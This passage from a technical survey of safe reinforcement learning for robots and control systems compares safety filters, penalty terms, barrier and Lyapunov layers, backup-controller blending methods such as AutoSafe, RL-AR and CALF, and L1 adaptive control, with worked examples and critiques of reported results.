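Both remedies for the filter in the policy improved performance on every task. The distance loss did best in navigation, where an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal and the best safe action tends to lie on the safety limit. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss on the other three tasks, where good actions more often lie inside the limit. In Markgraf and colleagues' statistical tests, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat the reward penalty on every task.

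The comparison makes the remedies look better than they are, because it shows the best of four attempts for each. Results also varied widely between test episodes, with a standard deviation of about 20 in navigation, so small differences mean little. The distance-loss results for the battery and heat pump are identical to the last digit under TD3 and A2C, which looks like a copying error and needs checking. Differentiating through the projection took 3.6 to 12.5 times as much computing time as leaving the filter in the environment, whereas the reward penalty added no measurable time.

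### When the penalty is too strong

In theory, the penalty need not change what the machine does. A policy can always avoid it by proposing the action that the filter would have chosen anyway, which leaves the executed actions and the task reward the same. A deterministic policy that can represent any function can therefore reach the same best reward whatever the penalty's weight.

This argument fails when the policy explores randomly. Suppose one motor has a limit of 1, the reward rises by 1 for each unit of executed push, and the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. If the mean proposal is exactly 1, half of the proposals are beyond the limit. Raising the mean slightly then increases the reward at a rate of only 0.5, because the filter cancels the change in the half beyond the limit. The penalty rises at a rate of 2w times the average overshoot,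 or 0.4w. If w is above about 1.25, the policy does better by lowering its mean, and the machine gets less push than it should. The critic can add to this bias, because a network fitting a steep penalty just beyond the limit may assign some of it to safe actions nearby.

Several results from Markgraf and colleagues show that a strong reward penalty can sharply lower the total reward. With TD3 on the battery and heat pump, a weight of 1 cut the filter's interventions from 17 per episode to none, but lowered the reward from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, the trained policy hardly ever triggered the filter even without a penalty, yet a weight of 2 lowered the reward from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation with A2C, the reward fell steadily from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 at a weight of 2, while interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode. If the policy had only been keeping too far from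 the limit, it would have triggered the filter less often, so something else must have gone wrong.

A penalty can also be necessary. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177.1 without a penalty and −24.6 with a penalty weight of 0.5, but only −156.4 with a weight of 2. The distance loss was much less sensitive to its weight on this task, scoring between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights.

The right penalty weight depends on the units. Switching from newtons to millinewtons multiplies the squared distance by a million. Kushwaha and Biron therefore divide each correction by half the motor's range before squaring it. With a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered, reaching returns of 134 to 137, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly. When they kept the penalty but trained the critic on executed actions, one run in ten still stalled.

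*SAGE* (2026), which concerns robots that work alongside people, describes a way to restore the slope by softening the projection itself. During training, the hard limit gives way to a cost on violations, with a stiffness κ. For the limit u₁ ≤ 1, the softened first push is

(a₁ + κ) / (1 + κ)

whenever a₁ is above 1. With κ = 9, the proposals 3 and 1.2 become 1.2 and 1.02, and the slope is 0.1 instead of 0. The softened action can itself break the limit, so the method uses it only to form proposals in training. A larger κ brings it closer to the safe action but weakens the slope in proportion.

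### Layers built from barriers and Lyapunov functions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) puts a barrier-function filter inside the policy. The filter allows for a range of possible disturbances, which a statistical model estimates from data. Differentiating through the filter removes the need for RL-CBF's second network, which only approximates past corrections.

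One study compared a differentiable safety layer with a filter in the environment, which was tested with and without an extra network. When a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among round obstacles, the differentiable layer helped only slightly. In a line of five cars, where the filter could brake or accelerate the learner's car sharply, the learner improved much faster with the differentiable layer. The filter without the extra network failed to produce a useful policy in several of the ten trials. No method caused a safety violation.

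These results seem to conflict with those of Markgraf and colleagues, who found that putting the filter in the policy was the weaker arrangement unless a remedy was added. The algorithms may explain the difference. Emam and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which draws proposals at random. Even if the typical proposal is unsafe, some draws may land inside the safe set, where the Jacobian removes none of the gradient. TD3 instead computes its policy update from a single proposal in each state. Neither paper tests this explanation.

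Emam and colleagues also wanted policies that would still work after the obstacles had moved. A critic trained with the filter learns low values around the old obstacles, because the filter slowed or diverted the robot there. Leaving aside a bonus for randomness, their critic normally learns from the first of these targets, and the modified version uses the second:

r + γQ(x′, a′ + c′)
r + γQ(x′, a′)

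Here x′ is the next state, a′ is the next proposal and c′ is the filter's correction to it. The modified critic still records the action the machine has just executed, but estimates future returns as if the filter will not act again. This resembles how Q-learning ignores interruptions, except that the filter stays fully active throughout training.

In tests on 200 new obstacle layouts, the wheeled robot reached its goal in 63% of them when trained with the modified target and 17% with the usual one. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 69% and 52%. Policies trained with neither obstacles nor a filter did better, reaching 81% and 87% respectively, so the modified target is mainly useful where unfiltered training would be too dangerous. The method also depends on the critic producing reasonable value estimates for next actions that the filter would never allow.

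Projection can enforce stability as well as safety. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, first design a linear controller that is stable under every disturbance within a known bound. The design also yields a Lyapunov function V. Their layer then projects the policy's proposal onto the set of actions that satisfy

V̇ ≤ −αV for every allowed disturbance

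where α is a positive constant. The set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action.

In one dimension, take ẋ = x + u + d, with a disturbance d no larger than 0.5|x|. For V = x² and α = 1, the condition becomes

xu ≤ −2x²

so any feedback u = −kx with a gain k of at least 2 passes. If the policy proposes −x, the layer raises it to −2x. If the policy proposes −2.414x, which is the best policy without disturbances, the layer leaves it alone. Unlike an added term of −5x, the layer acts only when the policy is too weak, and no proposal can cancel it. Loose bounds are still expensive, however. If the designer allows for disturbances of up to 4|x|, the minimum gain becomes 5.5, which is more than twice the best one.

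Donti and colleagues tested the layer on five simulated tasks. On a planar quadrotor, the robust linear controller had an average cost of 13.8 under ordinary conditions. A projected policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 8.3, close to the 7.7 that PPO reached without projection. Under disturbances chosen to do the most damage, the costs were 64.8 for the linear controller, 26.5 for the projected policy and 137.6 for the unprojected one. The layer guarantees stability but not a lower cost. On one artificial system, the projected policy cut the cost under ordinary conditions from 253 to 33 but raised the worst-case cost from 1,009 to 2,321.

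The Jacobian of this layer also loses a direction whenever the constraint is active, and Donti and colleagues do not correct for this. Their policy adds the output of a neural network to that of the linear controller. While the network's output is small, the proposed actions are in or near the stabilising set, which probably keeps the policy away from the plateau early in training.

### Alternating task steps and safety steps

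The corrected action can also serve as a training target, which avoids differentiating through the projection. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) does this for policies that learn by copying an expert instead of from reward. Each round of training starts with one step that brings the network's actions closer to the expert's, followed by a block of safety steps that train the network to reproduce the projections of its own actions. For the proposal (3, 0.5), the error in a safety step is (2, 0), which points along the direction that the Jacobian would have removed. After training, the network runs without a filter.

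A more familiar method adds the two errors together, with a weight λ on the safety error. Without a filter, this always leaves some violation. If the expert pushes with strength 3 and the limit is 1, the weighted sum is

½(u − 3)² + ½λ(u − 1)²

for pushes above the limit, and its minimum is at u = 1 + 2/(1 + λ). A weight of 10 gives 1.18 and a weight of 100 gives 1.02. No finite weight gives 1, because the safety error has no slope at the limit while the imitation error still does. Large weights also force the designer to take smaller training steps. Interleaving separates the two aims, so the safety steps can continue until the violation is small without an opposing pull from the expert.

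Changing one weight changes a network's actions in many states, so training cannot correct each state's action independently. The network may be unable to reproduce all the projected actions together, in which case further steps towards fixed targets achieve nothing. Cao and Borrelli therefore recompute the projections before every safety step. They prove that violations on the training states shrink to zero if each step moves the actions mainly towards the safe set and the blocks of safety steps keep getting longer. It is enough for block length to grow logarithmically with the number of rounds.

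The method was tested on a simulated racing car. The expert was itself unsafe, leaving the permitted track or turning too far from the track's direction in 31 of 120 episodes. The filter tried 57 actions around the proposed one and chose the closest that still let the car brake and return to the centre line. All the trained policies then drove without the filter.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
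|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Copy the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Weighted sum, best weight (λ = 0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Interleaving, fixed targets, λ = 10 | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Interleaving, recomputed targets, λ = 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

In interleaving, λ scales the safety steps and needs to be large enough. With λ at 1 or less, 12.7% of episodes had a violation, compared with 9.1% for the weighted sum. With λ at 10 and 100, interleaving was much safer than the weighted sum, and its lap times barely changed. The two methods used different optimisers for the safety error, which may account for some of the gap.

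Cao and Borrelli trace the improvement in racing to the training data. The learner did part of the driving while the expert labelled the states it reached, so a safer learner collected different examples. When they trained new networks by plain copying, 3.6% of episodes had a violation with data from interleaved runs, compared with 30.6% with data from ordinary runs. The convergence proof does not explain the improvement, because the filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and about nine tenths of the change in the network's actions fell on states that needed no correction. The proof also covers only the training states, and they recommend keeping a filter as a fallback when the car drives.

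## Sharing control between the policy and a backup controller

A blend can bring in the backup controller before the policy proposes an unsafe action, whereas projection changes only unsafe proposals. Blending preserves some of the learning signal, but it also changes actions that were already safe. How much this harms performance depends on the blending weight and the backup controller's quality.

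### A fixed share for the backup controller

The simplest blend gives the backup controller the same share in every state. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, set the share through a number μ, which can be zero or any positive value (they write it as λ):

u = a/(1 + μ) + μb(x)/(1 + μ)

The blending weight is therefore λ = μ/(1 + μ). At μ = 1 each side has half of the control, and at μ = 4 the backup controller has four fifths. The blended action is the u that minimises

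(u − a)² + μ(u − b)²

because setting the derivative to zero gives (u − a) + μ(u − b) = 0, which rearranges to the formula above. Statisticians call a penalty like the second term a regulariser, hence the name control regularisation.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to make training more repeatable. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different policies if they start from different random weights. Suppose that the proposal in some state has variance σ² across runs. The backup command is the same in every run, so only the policy's part of the blend varies, and

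variance of u = (1 − λ)²σ²

With μ = 4 this is 4% of σ². The price is bias. If the policy has learned the best action a*, the machine receives

u = a* + λ(b − a*)

On the spring, with a best push of 2, a backup command of −1 and λ = 0.8, the executed push is −0.4.

Cheng and colleagues state their limit on the bias in terms of total variation distance, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. The limit holds for the distance between the actions themselves, but not for total variation distance. For example, a policy that always pushes 2 and one that always pushes −0.4 have no action in common, so their total variation distance is the maximum, 1, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.8.

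A learner that accounts for the blend can avoid the bias by exaggerating its proposals, as long as its range allows. With λ = 0.8, it would have to propose 14 to obtain a push of 2. Exaggeration also undoes some of the reduction in variance, since larger proposals are likely to have larger errors.

The first of three test tasks was a simulated cart-pole, with a backup controller based on a model whose mass and length were off by about 60%. In the second, which used data recorded on an 8-mile stretch of public road, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars and had to save fuel without colliding. Its backup controller kept a large distance from the neighbouring cars but wasted fuel. The third task was a racing simulator. With the DDPG algorithm, giving the backup controller an intermediate share of control worked best. The best μ was about 4 on the cart-pole and 5 for the line of cars,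 so the backup controller supplied 80 to 83% of the executed action. Smaller backup shares gave worse results that varied more between runs, while larger ones left the policy little room to improve on the backup controller.

These results complicate the principle of minimal interference, because a large correction helped the policy to learn. Cheng and colleagues also tried two gentler methods on the cart-pole, penalising the policy for departing from the backup controller and training it beforehand to imitate that controller. Both gave lower rewards than the blend and still varied greatly between runs. However, the best share probably depends on the amount of training. More data can reduce the variance but not the bias, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results at low shares in the car task to a shortage of data.

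They also describe an adaptive version, which gives the policy more control as the critic's predictions improve. It measures the critic's error at each step and sets μ accordingly:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
μ = μ_max(1 − e^(−C|δ|))

The designer chooses μ_max and C. With μ_max = 9 and C = 1, an error of 2 gives the backup controller 89% of the control, and an error of 0.1 gives it 46%. The controller must use the error from the previous step, because it cannot compute the current error until the next state arrives. In the racing simulator, this version outperformed every fixed share.

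The rule's weakness is that δ measures how accurate the critic's predictions are, which is a poor guide to how good the policy is. A critic that has correctly learned that a bad policy earns low rewards makes small errors, so the rule gives the bad policy more control.

### When a blend is stable

A blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable. Take a machine whose push sets the rate at which its acceleration changes, d³x/dt³ = u, and two controllers:

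u₁ = −0.5x − ẋ − ẍ
u₂ = −90x − 10ẋ − 10ẍ

A loop of this kind is stable if all three gains are positive and the product of the last two exceeds the first. Both controllers meet this condition, since 1 × 1 is more than 0.5 and 10 × 10 is more than 90. An equal blend has gains of 45.25, 5.5 and 5.5. The product of the last two is 30.25, which is less than 45.25, so the machine's oscillations grow.

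Cheng and colleagues therefore rely on the stability of the backup controller alone. They design it with H∞ control, a method for making controllers tolerate disturbances, and treat whatever the policy contributes as a disturbance. The one-dimensional system ẋ = x + u illustrates the argument. With b = −5x, the blend gives

ẋ = −4x + (1 − λ)(a − b)

If the policy's command never differs from the backup command by more than 4, the state ends up within 1 − λ of the target. This bound is 0.2 for λ = 0.8 and 0.5 for λ = 0.5.

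Their theorem gives a region of this kind for nonlinear machines. One part of the region's radius shrinks as the backup controller's share grows, while the rest comes from model error and nonlinearity and does not depend on the share. The blend therefore preserves stability only approximately, since the state stays near the target but may not reach it. On the cart-pole, the largest deviation from the target shrank as μ rose. A small region is not always desirable, because the best path for the task may lie outside it.

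The designer needs a backup controller that stabilises the machine throughout the working region, a limit on how far the policy can depart from that controller, and a limit on the model error. Cheng and colleagues do not determine how poor a backup controller can be before it stops helping the policy learn, but the cart-pole result suggests that the model it is based on can be quite inaccurate.

### Adding a learned residual

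Residual learning keeps the fixed controller at full strength and adds the policy's output to it:

u = b(x) + a

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) proposes this for tasks in which the reward has two parts. One part depends on the robot's own movement, which a conventional controller handles well. The other depends on the objects it touches, where friction and contact are hard to model and learning is more useful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), for example, the fixed controller pulls the robot's hand towards the goal in proportion to the distance. Starting 5 cm above the goal, the hand arrives after about ten steps, so the policy does not have to find the route by random exploration.

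In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to six simulated manipulation tasks with difficulties such as noisy sensors, wrong models and badly calibrated controllers. The learned residual consistently improved on the initial controller. The method also succeeded on long tasks with rare rewards, where reinforcement learning from scratch failed.

A fixed blend is a kind of residual scheme, since it can be rewritten as u = b + (1 − λ)(a − b). The two differ in how much authority the policy has. In residual learning, if the task needs a command of 2 and the fixed controller outputs −1, the policy learns to add 3, and no bias remains as long as 3 is within its range. But the policy can also cancel the fixed controller completely, which raises the cancellation dilemma again. The stability argument in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* therefore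 leaves out the learned part. If the fixed controller is poor, the policy must use part of its training and range to undo the controller's commands.

### Learning where to rely on the backup controller

A fixed share is too large where the policy is already good and may be too small where it is untrained. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, let the share vary with the state. In their method, RL-AR, the backup controller plans several steps ahead with an approximate model of the system and rules out plans that break the safety limits. A separate neural network outputs the blending weight λ(s). It starts close to 1 everywhere, and training then moves it towards the weight that maximises the critic's estimate for the blended action:

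Q(s, λb + (1 − λ)a)

The method does not count visits to each state, but common states appear more often in the training data and so have more influence on the weight λ. Rare states tend to keep a weight near the initial value, although a network that lowers λ in one state may also lower it in similar states that the machine has never visited.

Tian and colleagues claim that the blend converges to the best policy without bias. They argue that if the policy has converged to the unique best action a* and the backup controller commands something else, any λ above zero moves the executed action away from a*, so the best weight is zero. This assumes that the policy converges, which is most of the difficulty. At first, almost every executed action is close to the backup command, so the critic has little evidence about the actions the policy proposes. With λ = 0.99, an exploration step of 1 changes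 the executed action by only 0.01.

The proof that each change to the weight improves performance assumes a critic that predicts the results of continuing with the blend, but the algorithm trains its critic as if the policy will act alone from the next step onwards. The two critics agree once λ is zero. Until then, the algorithm's critic may undervalue states that are safe only because the backup controller will help.

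The empirical results are stronger. Tian and colleagues counted failures in the first 100 training episodes on four simulated tasks and averaged the counts over five runs for each method. The unprotected learner was SAC, the algorithm that RL-AR uses to train its policy.

| Method | Blood glucose, insulin only | Blood glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
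| Backup controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC without protection | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

Residual learning started from a similar planning controller but failed several times on every task, which supports the concern about its unlimited authority. After training, RL-AR received more reward than SAC on three tasks and about as much on the cart-pole.

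Safety during training depends on how accurate the backup controller's model is. Tian and colleagues varied how fast insulin leaves the simulated patient's blood and how fast its effect fades. Failures occurred only when both rates were at most three eighths of the values in the model. Insulin then acts for much longer than the backup controller expects, so the controller probably gives too much. Its commands caused all the failures, and the learned policy eventually corrected them. Giving the backup controller more weight would have made these cases worse.

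RL-AR has no separate safety check, so it loses its protection as λ approaches zero. Tian and colleagues prove that the blend's return stays close to the backup controller's when λ is near 1. But their bound on the difference is proportional to the number of possible states, so it is infinite for continuous tasks like those in the experiments.

### The smallest weight that meets a risk limit

Another approach derives the weight from an explicit risk limit. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, consider linear machines with random disturbances. At each step, their controller looks for the smallest λ between 0 and 1 that satisfies

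P(next state is in the safe set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the accepted risk. If the policy's proposal already meets the condition, λ is zero and the machine executes the proposal unchanged.

Suppose the next position is x + u + w, where w is random with standard deviation 0.1, and the position must stay below 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. The machine is at x = 0.5, the policy proposes u = 0.5, the backup controller commands u = −0.3, and ε is 5%. Esmaeili and colleagues require the average next position to be at least √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations below the limit, which is 4.36 here. The combined command u can therefore be at most 0.064, so the backup controller must have a weight of at least 0.55. Their formula works for any distribution with the same mean and variance, but they assume the disturbance is normal. In that case 1.64 standard deviations would be enough and the minimum weight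 would be 0.21, so the controller intervenes more than it needs to.

In this example, a proposal of 0.4 would also become 0.064, with a weight of 0.48. The weight depends on the proposal and cancels the difference between the two proposals, so this blend causes action aliasing, as projection does. A blend avoids this only if its weight depends on the state alone and stays below 1.

In a simulated two-variable system, Esmaeili and colleagues compared the controllers over 100 runs.

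| Controller | Average cost | Runs that stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller without safety limits | 136,270 | 0 |
| Backup controller alone | 137,360 | 100 |
| Blend of the two | 136,520 | 100 |

The blend recovered 77% of the difference in cost between the backup controller and the unsafe optimum. In a second simulation, the blend kept a car travelling at 27.7 metres a second within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane, but the optimal controller alone did not. Both experiments used a finished policy, so they do not test how the blend affects learning.

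The backup controller must keep the machine in the safe set with high probability despite the disturbances. Esmaeili and colleagues learn such a controller from data and choose its gains to minimise the variance of safety violations. They also need a prior estimate of how a push affects the state, along with its uncertainty. When they applied the same blending rule to a backup controller designed as if there were no noise, the system crossed its limits. Even a good backup controller leaves some risk over a long run, because the limit on risk applies to each step separately. If every step independently carried the full 5% risk, the machine would have a 0.6% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

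### How AutoSafe blends and when it stops blending

AutoSafe, the method of Cao and colleagues from 2026, combines a weight that depends only on the state with a hard limit at the edge of the safe set. The policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution. If this has mean m and variance σ², the executed action (1 − λ)a + λb also follows a normal distribution, with

mean = (1 − λ)m + λb
variance = (1 − λ)²σ²

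Suppose the policy's mean is 3, its standard deviation is 0.5 and the backup command is −1. At λ = 0.25, the executed action has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.375. At λ = 0.9, the mean is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.05. As λ rises near danger, the blend shifts the average action towards the backup command and reduces exploration. The factor (1 − λ)², which reduced differences between training runs in control regularisation, here reduces randomness within a single run.

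Cao and colleagues first derive an ideal weight from a risk limit like the one above, assuming that the safety margin changes linearly between the two commands. Let L be the policy's average margin minus an allowance for its randomness, and let S be the margin under the backup command. If L is negative, the smallest sufficient weight is

λ = −L / (S − L)

This is the policy's shortfall divided by the improvement available from switching completely to the backup controller. With L = −1 and S = 3, for example, the weight is 0.25. Estimating these quantities during training is unreliable, so AutoSafe uses a simpler formula with the same general behaviour:

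λ = (e^(p(1 − d)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

Here d is the normalised safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. The backup controller's weight rises from 0 to 1 as the machine approaches the edge, and a larger sharpness p delays this rise. At a margin of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(e^(p/2) + 1), which gives the backup controller 38% of the control with p = 1 and 0.7% with p = 10. An extra output of the policy network sets p between 1 and 25 in each state, and training adjusts it together with the policy. At p = 25 the blend is close to a hard switch, with a weight of only 8% at a margin of 0.1.

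The hard trigger still switches to the backup controller when a violation is imminent, so safety does not depend on learning a good value of p. If the trigger's monitor uses only the state, λ has already risen to 1 when the trigger fires, so the switch causes no jump. A monitor that also uses the proposed action can fire before λ reaches 1 and cause a jump.

AutoSafe's training objective gives the policy an incentive, unrelated to the task, to keep the blending weight λ low. The policy is trained with SAC, which adds a bonus for random actions, and blending in the backup controller makes the executed actions less random. For one motor, this changes the bonus by α log(1 − λ), where α is the bonus's weight in the objective. On the cart-pole, with α = 0.1, a blending weight of 0.9 lowers the bonus by 0.23 a step, while the task reward is at most 1 a step. The policy can reduce this loss by staying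 away from the edge of the safe set, which helps safety, or by raising p, which delays the backup controller.

### AutoSafe's results

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a cart-pole at a position 0.1 metres from the backup controller's target, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot across uneven ground to collect and deliver a virtual package. In each task, the backup controller was a linear feedback law with a safe set computed from an approximate model. The table gives the average return, followed by the average number of safety violations, over five runs.

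| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without protection | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
| Residual learning | 477.6 / 16.4 | −503.3 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 1,259 | 1,493.5 / 523 |
| Learned blend, no hard trigger | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,150 | 477.4 / 961 |
| Projection with a barrier function | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
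| Hard switch to the backup controller | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe was the only method with no violations on any task. It matched the return of the unprotected learner on the cart-pole, and no other method performed nearly as well on the quadrotor.

Some of the comparisons are less favourable to AutoSafe than they look. The quadrotor and four-legged robot tasks used a more cautious setting than the other two, with the backup controller taking over completely when half of the safety margin remained. With the setting from the other tasks, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of these two. The extra caution raised its return on the quadrotor from 498 to 741 but lowered it on the four-legged robot from 3,485 to 2,015. When the backup controller took over with three quarters of the margin left,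 neither AutoSafe nor the hard switch had any violations on the four-legged robot, and the hard switch had the higher return, at 1,970 against 1,479. On the glucose task, the hard switch did slightly better than AutoSafe at all four settings that gave the policy some control.

The projection baseline's design also makes it weak. It applies a barrier condition directly to the position limits, so the condition depends on the cart's velocity. Force changes velocity only over time and does not appear in the condition, so the filter cannot choose a better action or correct a violation. Cao and colleagues report that the filter's optimisation problem often had no solution near the edge of the safe set and that further tuning might help. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well-designed projection would perform.

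The learned blend without a trigger represents methods such as RL-AR, but it did far worse here than in the experiments of Tian and colleagues. Their backup controller was a planner that predicts several steps ahead, whereas this version had only linear feedback. The network that sets the weight maximised reward alone, and Cao and colleagues observed that violations increased sharply as the weight fell. The lack of a hard limit may be harder to notice when the backup controller is capable.

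The comparison between hard switching and AutoSafe is the most direct evidence on whether a backup controller interferes with learning. In the cart-pole test where hard switching stalled and AutoSafe kept learning, AutoSafe set a larger p when the task's target was further from the backup controller's, which gave the backup controller less weight in the same state. The backup controller's weight rose mainly after the safety margin had fallen below about 0.3.

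Cao and colleagues blame frequent overrides for the stalling, but their tests at different settings suggest that the size of the jump between commands may matter more than the number of jumps. On the cart-pole, moving the hard switch further inside the safe set should trigger it more often, yet the average return rose from 384.5 to 430.5 and the standard deviation between runs fell from 127.9 to 2.4. Switching earlier may make the jump smaller because the backup command is proportional to the distance from its target. With three quarters of the margin left, the machine is half as far from that target as at the edge of the safe set, so the command is half as large.

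Compared with a hard switch, AutoSafe makes the backup controller act earlier, reduces exploration near the edge, and passes the learning signal through the blend. No experiment separates these effects. Cao and colleagues replaced the learned sharpness p with schedules that increased it over time, and performance changed noticeably only on the quadrotor. Learning p therefore seems less important than blending smoothly.

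They also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole. A small computer ran the policy 50 times a second while a remote workstation updated the policy's weights. Over three runs, the system improved without unsafe behaviour, and the backup controller's share of control fell.

AutoSafe's backup controller can be mediocre at the task, provided it reliably recovers the machine. On the quadrotor, the backup controller scored about 10 when running alone, against 741 for AutoSafe. Errors in the safety calculation, which uses a linear approximation of the machine, are more serious. Hard switching to the certified backup controller still produced an average of 50 violations on the quadrotor. An overly cautious model is safer, but it shrinks the safe set and gives the policy less room to explore.

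### Switching on a certificate

The methods so far set how much control the policy has based on the critic's prediction error, the expected reward, or the distance to danger. In CALF, the method by Osinenko and colleagues that uses the critic as a Lyapunov function, the policy acts alone at each step where the critic can certify progress towards the target, and the backup controller acts alone at all other steps.

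At each new state, the agent picks the action with the lowest cost according to the last critic weights it accepted. It then looks for new weights that fit the recorded costs and pass the method's test of a minimum drop and two bounds:

Q_new ≤ Q_last − ν
C₁‖x‖² ≤ Q_new ≤ C₂‖x‖²

Here Q_last is the critic's value at the last successful step, ν is the minimum drop, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. If no weights pass, the backup controller acts and Q_last stays fixed, so the critic's value cannot rise in the meantime.

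The minimum drop, ν, limits the number of learned actions in each episode. If the critic's value starts at 30 and ν is 0.1, at most 299 updates can succeed after the start, which is about 30 seconds at ten steps a second. With ν = 1, the limit is 29 updates, or about three seconds. A smaller ν gives the policy more freedom but lets it take longer to reach the target. The constant C₁ limits how far the machine can stray from the target. With C₁ = 1 and the same starting value, no update can succeed when the machine is more than 5.5 units away, because the critic's value would have to exceed 30.

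*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024), a companion paper, contrasts CALF with shields that permanently block some actions. If ν is small enough and the critic is flexible enough, CALF can try any finite sequence of actions without interruption, because the critic can satisfy the test by lowering its estimates even when the machine has made no real progress. This leaves more room for exploration. CALF guarantees that the machine eventually reaches the target, but it does not prohibit dangerous actions along the way, so it is not a safety filter.

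Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive to a target past a patch of ground where it could move at only 1 centimetre a second. The backup controller did not account for the patch. CALF reached the target in every episode and achieved a lower cost than the backup controller. In the best episode of each of the 25 training runs, it drove around the patch. SARSA, a standard algorithm on which CALF's learning rule is based, never reached the target. A modified SARSA that kept the critic's last successful weights but had no backup controller reached it in some runs. Planning 15 steps ahead with a model gave the lowest cost, but CALF outperformed a 10-step planner.

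The modified version, which keeps only critic weights that pass the test, had some success, while the full method with the backup controller succeeded reliably. Osinenko and colleagues conclude that stabilising every episode also helps the agent learn, probably because it regularly experiences reaching the target.

CALF needs a backup controller that can bring the machine to the target from any state in which it might take over. This controller can be slow or inefficient, since the policy can improve on it while the budget lasts. If it cannot stabilise the machine, the certificate offers no protection, because the backup controller takes over permanently once the budget runs out.

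## Keeping corrections out of training

CALF's backup controller acts during training, so its corrections affect the data the policy learns from. A designer can avoid this by training the policy without corrections and adding a stabilising term to the finished controller. Another option is a policy whose form keeps it stable or safe whatever its weights, so it needs no corrections.

### Adding the term to a finished policy

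Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, start with a policy that works well on a nominal model, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The real machine differs from this model, perhaps because it carries a heavier load or one of its motors has weakened:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + σ

The mismatch σ is everything the model leaves out, and it may depend on time, the state and the push. L1 adaptive control estimates σ from the machine's motion and cancels as much of it as the motors can.

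The controller runs three calculations alongside the policy. A state predictor simulates the machine, using the nominal model, the push that the machine actually receives and the current estimate σ̂:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + σ̂ − a(x̂ − x)

Here x̂ is the predicted state, and the positive constant a pulls the prediction back towards the measured state. Every T seconds, an adaptive law turns the prediction error into a new estimate:

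σ̂ = −a(x̂ − x) / (e^(aT) − 1)

The control law then takes the part of σ̂ that the motors can reproduce, passes it through a low-pass filter, and subtracts the result from the policy's output. The filter follows slow changes and smooths out fast ones, so the estimate can update as fast as the computer permits without every jump and all the sensor noise reaching the motors. With the setting Cheng and colleagues used in simulation, the filter passes on 63% of a sudden change within 5 milliseconds.

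If an unexpected force adds 1 to ẋ in the system ẋ = x + u under its best policy, u = −2.414x, the state settles at 0.71 without compensation. With a = 10 and T = 0.002 seconds, the estimate of the force reaches 0.98 after one sample and stays there. The added term cancels all but 0.02 of the force, and the state settles at 0.014. In general, the estimate of a constant mismatch settles at e^(−aT) times the true value, so faster sampling makes it more accurate.

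This term takes its strength and direction from the measured mismatch, so it doesn't need the worst-case bound that the earlier robustifying terms need to set their strength. The designer still has to know f and g, and whether each motor pushes in the expected direction.

### When the term stays near zero

Subtracting the machine's equation from the predictor's gives the equation for the prediction error e = x̂ − x:

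de/dt = −ae + σ̂ − σ

The error starts at zero. If the machine matches its model, σ is zero, so the error stays at zero. The estimate therefore stays at zero too, and the machine executes the policy's output unchanged. On real hardware, sensor noise and small modelling errors keep the estimate slightly away from zero.

L1 adaptive control protects a good policy against changes in the machine, but the equation shows that it cannot correct the policy's own approximation errors. The predictor receives the same control input as the machine, so a badly chosen input causes no prediction error for the added term to correct. If the policy for ẋ = x + u applies only −0.5x, the state grows, the predictor forecasts the growth correctly, and the added term does nothing.

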